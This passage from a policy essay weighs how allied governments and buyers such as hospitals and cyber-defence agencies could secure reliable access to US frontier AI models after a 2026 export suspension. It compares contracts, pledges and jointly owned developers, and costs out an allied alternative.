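| Framework contract | Agreed terms for ministries and companies | US developer | US government | Money and a long commitment | Not with the new models |
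| Company continuity pledge | A legal challenge, perhaps a back-up copy | US developer or a custodian abroad | US government, or a custodian unwilling to defy it | Normal fees | Only if a custodian ran the copy |
| Central project | A share of the output | The project | Host government | Money, perhaps restraint | Only if the host was not the United States |
| Benefit-sharing | Money, compute or access | Frontier state, unless it hands over weights | Frontier state | Little | Only with compute and weights already delivered |
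| Jointly owned developer | Part-ownership and a copy of the model | Members | Host or the members jointly | Capital | Yes, for members |

None of these would have helped ENISA that evening, because it didn't yet have Mythos 5. A guarantee against interruption protects existing customers, but an agency still waiting for access needs a promise about when supply will start. That promise is harder to get because the supplier gives up control over a model whose dangers it is still learning about.

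#### A pledge by the US government

Reiners wants Washington to reassure Europeans by guaranteeing their access to American AI. A presidential statement would probably not have stopped the June letter. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the effects on allies "weren't even seriously considered", so officials would likely have overlooked the statement too. A regulation exempting allied countries would be stronger, but the department that wrote it could change it. A law could require officials to publish their reasons and give 30 days' notice before restricting users in an allied country, and it could let those users go to court.

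Even that law might have failed, because Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time and so could not have kept serving exempt foreigners while blocking others. Congress or the department could avoid this by basing the exemption on where a customer's organisation is registered. Anthropic can confirm that a hospital is in Manchester without knowing its nurses' nationalities.

#### Parity in return for data centres

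In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed trading compute for access. Developers are short of inference capacity. A country that can get a gigawatt of data centres running in one to two years would host them, and in return the developer would offer that country every model it sells commercially in the United States. Leicht knew of no existing deal that included this guarantee but expected future deals to include it.

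Leicht would prefer a deal with a company to one with Washington. A government can withdraw access over an unrelated dispute, such as the one over food safety standards, which American negotiators brought into talks on a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025. A developer with billions of dollars' worth of chips in Britain would have its own reasons to lobby for an exemption. But companies can change their minds too, as OpenAI did when it backed away from its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

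Leicht argues that the June suspension didn't breach parity, because nobody in any market could use Fable 5. That is literally true, but it doesn't help the hospital. Parity also held only because Anthropic couldn't check identities well enough. The order barred only foreigners, so with better checks Anthropic would have kept its American customers and dropped the rest.

This weakens Leicht's main reason for thinking parity would hold, which is that a government with serious security worries would not leave a model on sale to thousands of lightly checked American companies. In June the Commerce Department was apparently willing to do that. A week after the interview, it also let Mythos 5 return to American organisations while foreign partners waited. That would have broken a parity contract covering Mythos. The buyer could have sued Anthropic, which would have pointed to the order. The host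 government's better remedy would have been its control over the data centre's electricity and permits, though the country could have lost the data centre by using it.

#### Promises by developers

Leicht also proposes framework agreements between governments and developers. One part would supply ministries directly, and the other would set conditions for every contract the country's companies sign. These agreements would improve on ordinary online access, where young companies keep changing prices and models and customers have little power to object.

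No such contract could have kept Fable 5 running against a legal order, but one could have kept the hospital working. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a clause requiring the company to maintain an older model and help customers test it in advance would have given the hospital something to switch to that evening. The contract could also include refunds, compensation for switching costs and immediate notice of any government order. The cyber-defence agency would have gained less, because no older model could match Mythos 5.

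Some companies promise to resist a cut-off. In April 2025 Microsoft told European customers that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. A similar pledge from Anthropic would have led to a lawsuit on 12 June but would not have kept the service running, because the company faced criminal charges if it disobeyed. A back-up copy of the model's weights could have restored service if a custodian had suitable chips ready. The custodian would then have had to decide whether to defy American export law, which also applies to American technology abroad, and a Swiss company with American customers might well refuse to do so.

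#### Shared projects

The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a central project that would train frontier models and distribute access to them, and compares it to an enrichment plant that supplies fuel. Members would receive the product without the technology. The comparison is good, and it also points to the proposal's weakness. Iran owned a stake in Eurodif but received no uranium, because France controlled the plant. If the central project were in Virginia, the Commerce Department could likewise cut off members' access with a letter. A treaty giving that decision to a joint board would help, because American officials would have to break an agreement with many countries at once to cut off access themselves.

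Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, examined in 2025 how frontier states could share the benefits of AI with others, for example through money, computing resources or access to models. These are sensible ways to help countries that have little to trade, but shared access is weak protection against a cut-off because the giver can suspend it and the recipient has paid for nothing. Compute and weights already delivered are much safer. The closest thing in diplomacy so far is the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August 2026. ITIF describes its aims as expanding access to AI and building digital infrastructure, which give no particular hospital a claim to access.

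A jointly owned developer is the only design that clearly passes the test for its members. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Oxford and Uppsala, argues that mid-sized economies can't reach the frontier alone, and that unless they work together they must choose between "dependency and weakness". If several of them had owned a model and run it on their own territory, Washington could not have switched it off with a letter in June. The United States could still have refused to sell them more chips, but that would not have affected the hospital for months.

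Customers in countries outside the core group would be less secure. In Leicht's version, countries that contribute money without joining the core would get guaranteed access "one rung below" the members, but no full vote. A hospital in one of those countries would depend on the members' goodwill much as it depended on Washington's in June.

### The hardest terms to write

#### Security exceptions

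Any American government would insist on a national security exception and want to decide for itself when it applies. Trade law has had the same problem for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that it could review such claims, but the United States maintains that each government judges its own security interests.

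A buyer is unlikely to get the exception removed, so it should try to limit its use. The agreement could require a named official to give written reasons for each suspension, which would lapse after 14 days unless that official renewed it. In June, this time limit would have forced a decision on the 26th. The agreement could also require officials to restrict only the dangerous function or customer where possible. Compensation would also help, because a government that has to pay for a false alarm will examine the evidence more carefully.

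#### A frontier that keeps moving

A guarantee of access to a specific model soon becomes worthless. Fable 5, for example, had a rough open-weight equal within six months. A promise of "frontier" access avoids that problem but leaves room for disagreement about which models qualify, since a developer can rank first in mathematics and third in cybersecurity.

The easiest promise to check would be that a developer will offer each new model to buyers in the partner country no later than 30 days after offering it to similar buyers in the United States. Nobody would need to define a frontier model, and the buyer could find both dates in the developer's announcements. Hospitals could compare their access with that of American hospitals, and cyber-defence agencies could do the same with their American counterparts. The comparison between agencies would require disclosure, because governments rarely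 announce which models their security services use.

#### Models that developers never sell

A parity clause that promises the same access as American customers would not secure a model that American customers cannot buy either. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many thought the strongest ones could not be released safely. A developer could withhold its best model from every customer without breaching the clause, even while it used the model to build better products and the US government consulted the results.

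A buyer can't reasonably demand a model that its developer considers unsafe to release, but it could ask for some of the work done with that model. For example, if Anthropic used an internal model to search for flaws in software that hospitals in its own country and the buyer's rely on, it could send the fixes to both health services on the same day. The agreement would have to specify the software and the timing, and the buyer would have to rely on the developer to report its findings honestly. For cyber defence, this might still be more useful than late access to the model.

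#### Rationing scarce compute

A developer can offer a foreign buyer the same models as Americans and still give it very little use of them. Suppose a developer serves 80 units of work to American customers and 20 to foreign ones, and a failure leaves it with capacity for 70. If it serves Americans first, foreigners get nothing. If it cuts everyone by the same share, foreign customers get:

20 × (70 ÷ 100) = 14 units

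A guarantee should therefore state an amount and a rule for shortages. The IEA's 1974 sharing formula is a useful model, since it spread an oil shortage across all members. The buyer's government could then decide which of its users come first, giving the 14 units to hospitals before advertising agencies. Developers will resist a fixed amount because they can't sell reserved capacity to other customers. Hosting data centres gives a country some bargaining power, since it adds to the capacity the developer is asked to share.

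#### Misuse by the buyer

The supplier also needs protection, because a foreign company might pass its access to hackers or have partners that Washington distrusts. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the June order came partly because Anthropic had given access to Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of having links to China.

Leicht expects any deal on restricted models to include security standards set largely by Washington, covering computer systems and ties to China. Buyers would prefer to help write those standards. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that both sides apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". With agreed standards, a developer could suspend only the customer that broke them. In June, by contrast, the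 hospital in Manchester lost its service because of a jailbreak found at an American company.

### Whether Washington should keep its discretion

American officials have a serious argument against binding themselves, because new models can have dangerous abilities that nobody discovers until after release. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. If a similar discovery came after the United States had promised a model to 30 countries, officials would want to act the same day, without first consulting lawyers about notice periods.

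Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, defends a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, which he says also protects friends and partners from being attacked or compromised (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). A slow release gives software companies time to repair flaws before criminals can look for them.

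The risk that someone could use a model to attack a power station is a good reason to delay the model's first release and to give governments emergency powers that expire. It is a weaker reason to cut off existing users by nationality, since a British hospital is no more likely than an American one to misuse the model. If the United States promised to treat allied users like American ones, officials could still withdraw a dangerous model from everyone.

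Reiners thinks Europeans have exaggerated the danger of a deliberate shut-off. Reiners describes the June order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak and says officials used export controls because they had no other tool. Reiners also argues that the White House could coerce its allies without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop serving customers. Leicht agrees that allies were not the target.

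Both are probably right about the motive, but a buyer should worry about how often supply will fail, whatever the reason. Officials will rarely choose to ruin an American company to punish France, but they may often be in a hurry, and in June a domestic dispute was enough to cut off the rest of the world. An accidental cut-off is also harder to prevent by bargaining, because the people ordering it aren't thinking about the other side's leverage.

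If Washington doesn't intend to use access as a weapon, it would give up little by guaranteeing it, and Reiners argues that it would gain a good deal. Fear of a shut-off makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive to Europeans and encourages the EU and Canada to look for alternatives together. The administration reasoned the same way about China in 2025, when it relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips partly because cutting off Chinese buyers would send them to Huawei. Its refusal to give Viola even an informal promise suggests that it values its freedom to restrict access more than Reiners thinks it should.

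### What it would cost to build an alternative

Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier developer of their own for about $500 billion over four years. The core would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with an invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The main items are:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to voters, industries and host regions to keep their support | 80 |
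| Staff | 65 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid connections | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for writing code | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. The largest item can be checked against other estimates. The plan needs about 3 million chips. At the ratio in the Carnegie model, they would draw 7.7 gigawatts, more than the 5 to 6 that Leicht assumes, and Epoch AI puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion:

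7.7 × $38 billion ≈ $290 billion

The budget therefore looks about right, though the coalition might need more electricity than Leicht expects. The EU, Canada and Australia could afford the project, which would cost $125 billion a year for four years, or roughly half a percent of their combined output. But Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to pay, because the model has no clear market and American pressure or a change of government could end the project.

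Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Reed's (2026) summary of the interview. At that rate, a coalition that spent a year negotiating would face a bill of $700 billion.

The project would also depend on American supplies while it was trying to end that dependence. Nearly all its chips would come from Nvidia, and its engineers would at first need American coding agents. Leicht thinks the project might take two years to produce a frontier model if all went well. The US government could block the chips at any point during that time, as it had blocked Fable 5. To prevent this, Leicht proposes threatening to withhold goods that American companies need, such as ASML's lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Building an alternative would therefore require a guarantee of chip supply, backed by threats.

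In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that the allies should use the same leverage to bargain for access before they spend $500 billion. ASML's monopoly alone has earned the Netherlands little influence, because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade. A coalition that combined Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy would be harder to bully. It could still break up if Washington offered one member a better deal, but so could Leicht's project, and finding that out during a negotiation would be much cheaper.

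It makes sense for the allies to bargain first, but their leverage may not last if they use it repeatedly. If they threatened to withhold memory chips in 2027, American companies would start looking for other suppliers, and the same threat might then protect a joint developer less well in 2029.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts access to the best models, such a developer can't see the models it is supposed to copy, and if Washington doesn't, importing them is cheaper. That reasoning holds for cyber defence, where a few months can decide who finds a flaw first. It is too strict for the hospital, which needs a model that works and can use an open-weight one for a tiny fraction of the cost. The $500 billion would mainly protect uses that require the newest model.

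Researchers at Uppsala object that no access guarantee, however reliable, gives the customer a say over safety. A government with perfect access to American models would still have no vote on what their developers train, how they test it or when they stop. If one of those models caused a disaster, that government's citizens could suffer along with everyone else's. Part-ownership of a multinational developer would give a government a vote, but only over that developer. The American companies would carry on as before, possibly faster because they had a new competitor. Allies would gain a real say over the most advanced models only through a project that included the United States, which already controls most of those models and has the least reason to join.
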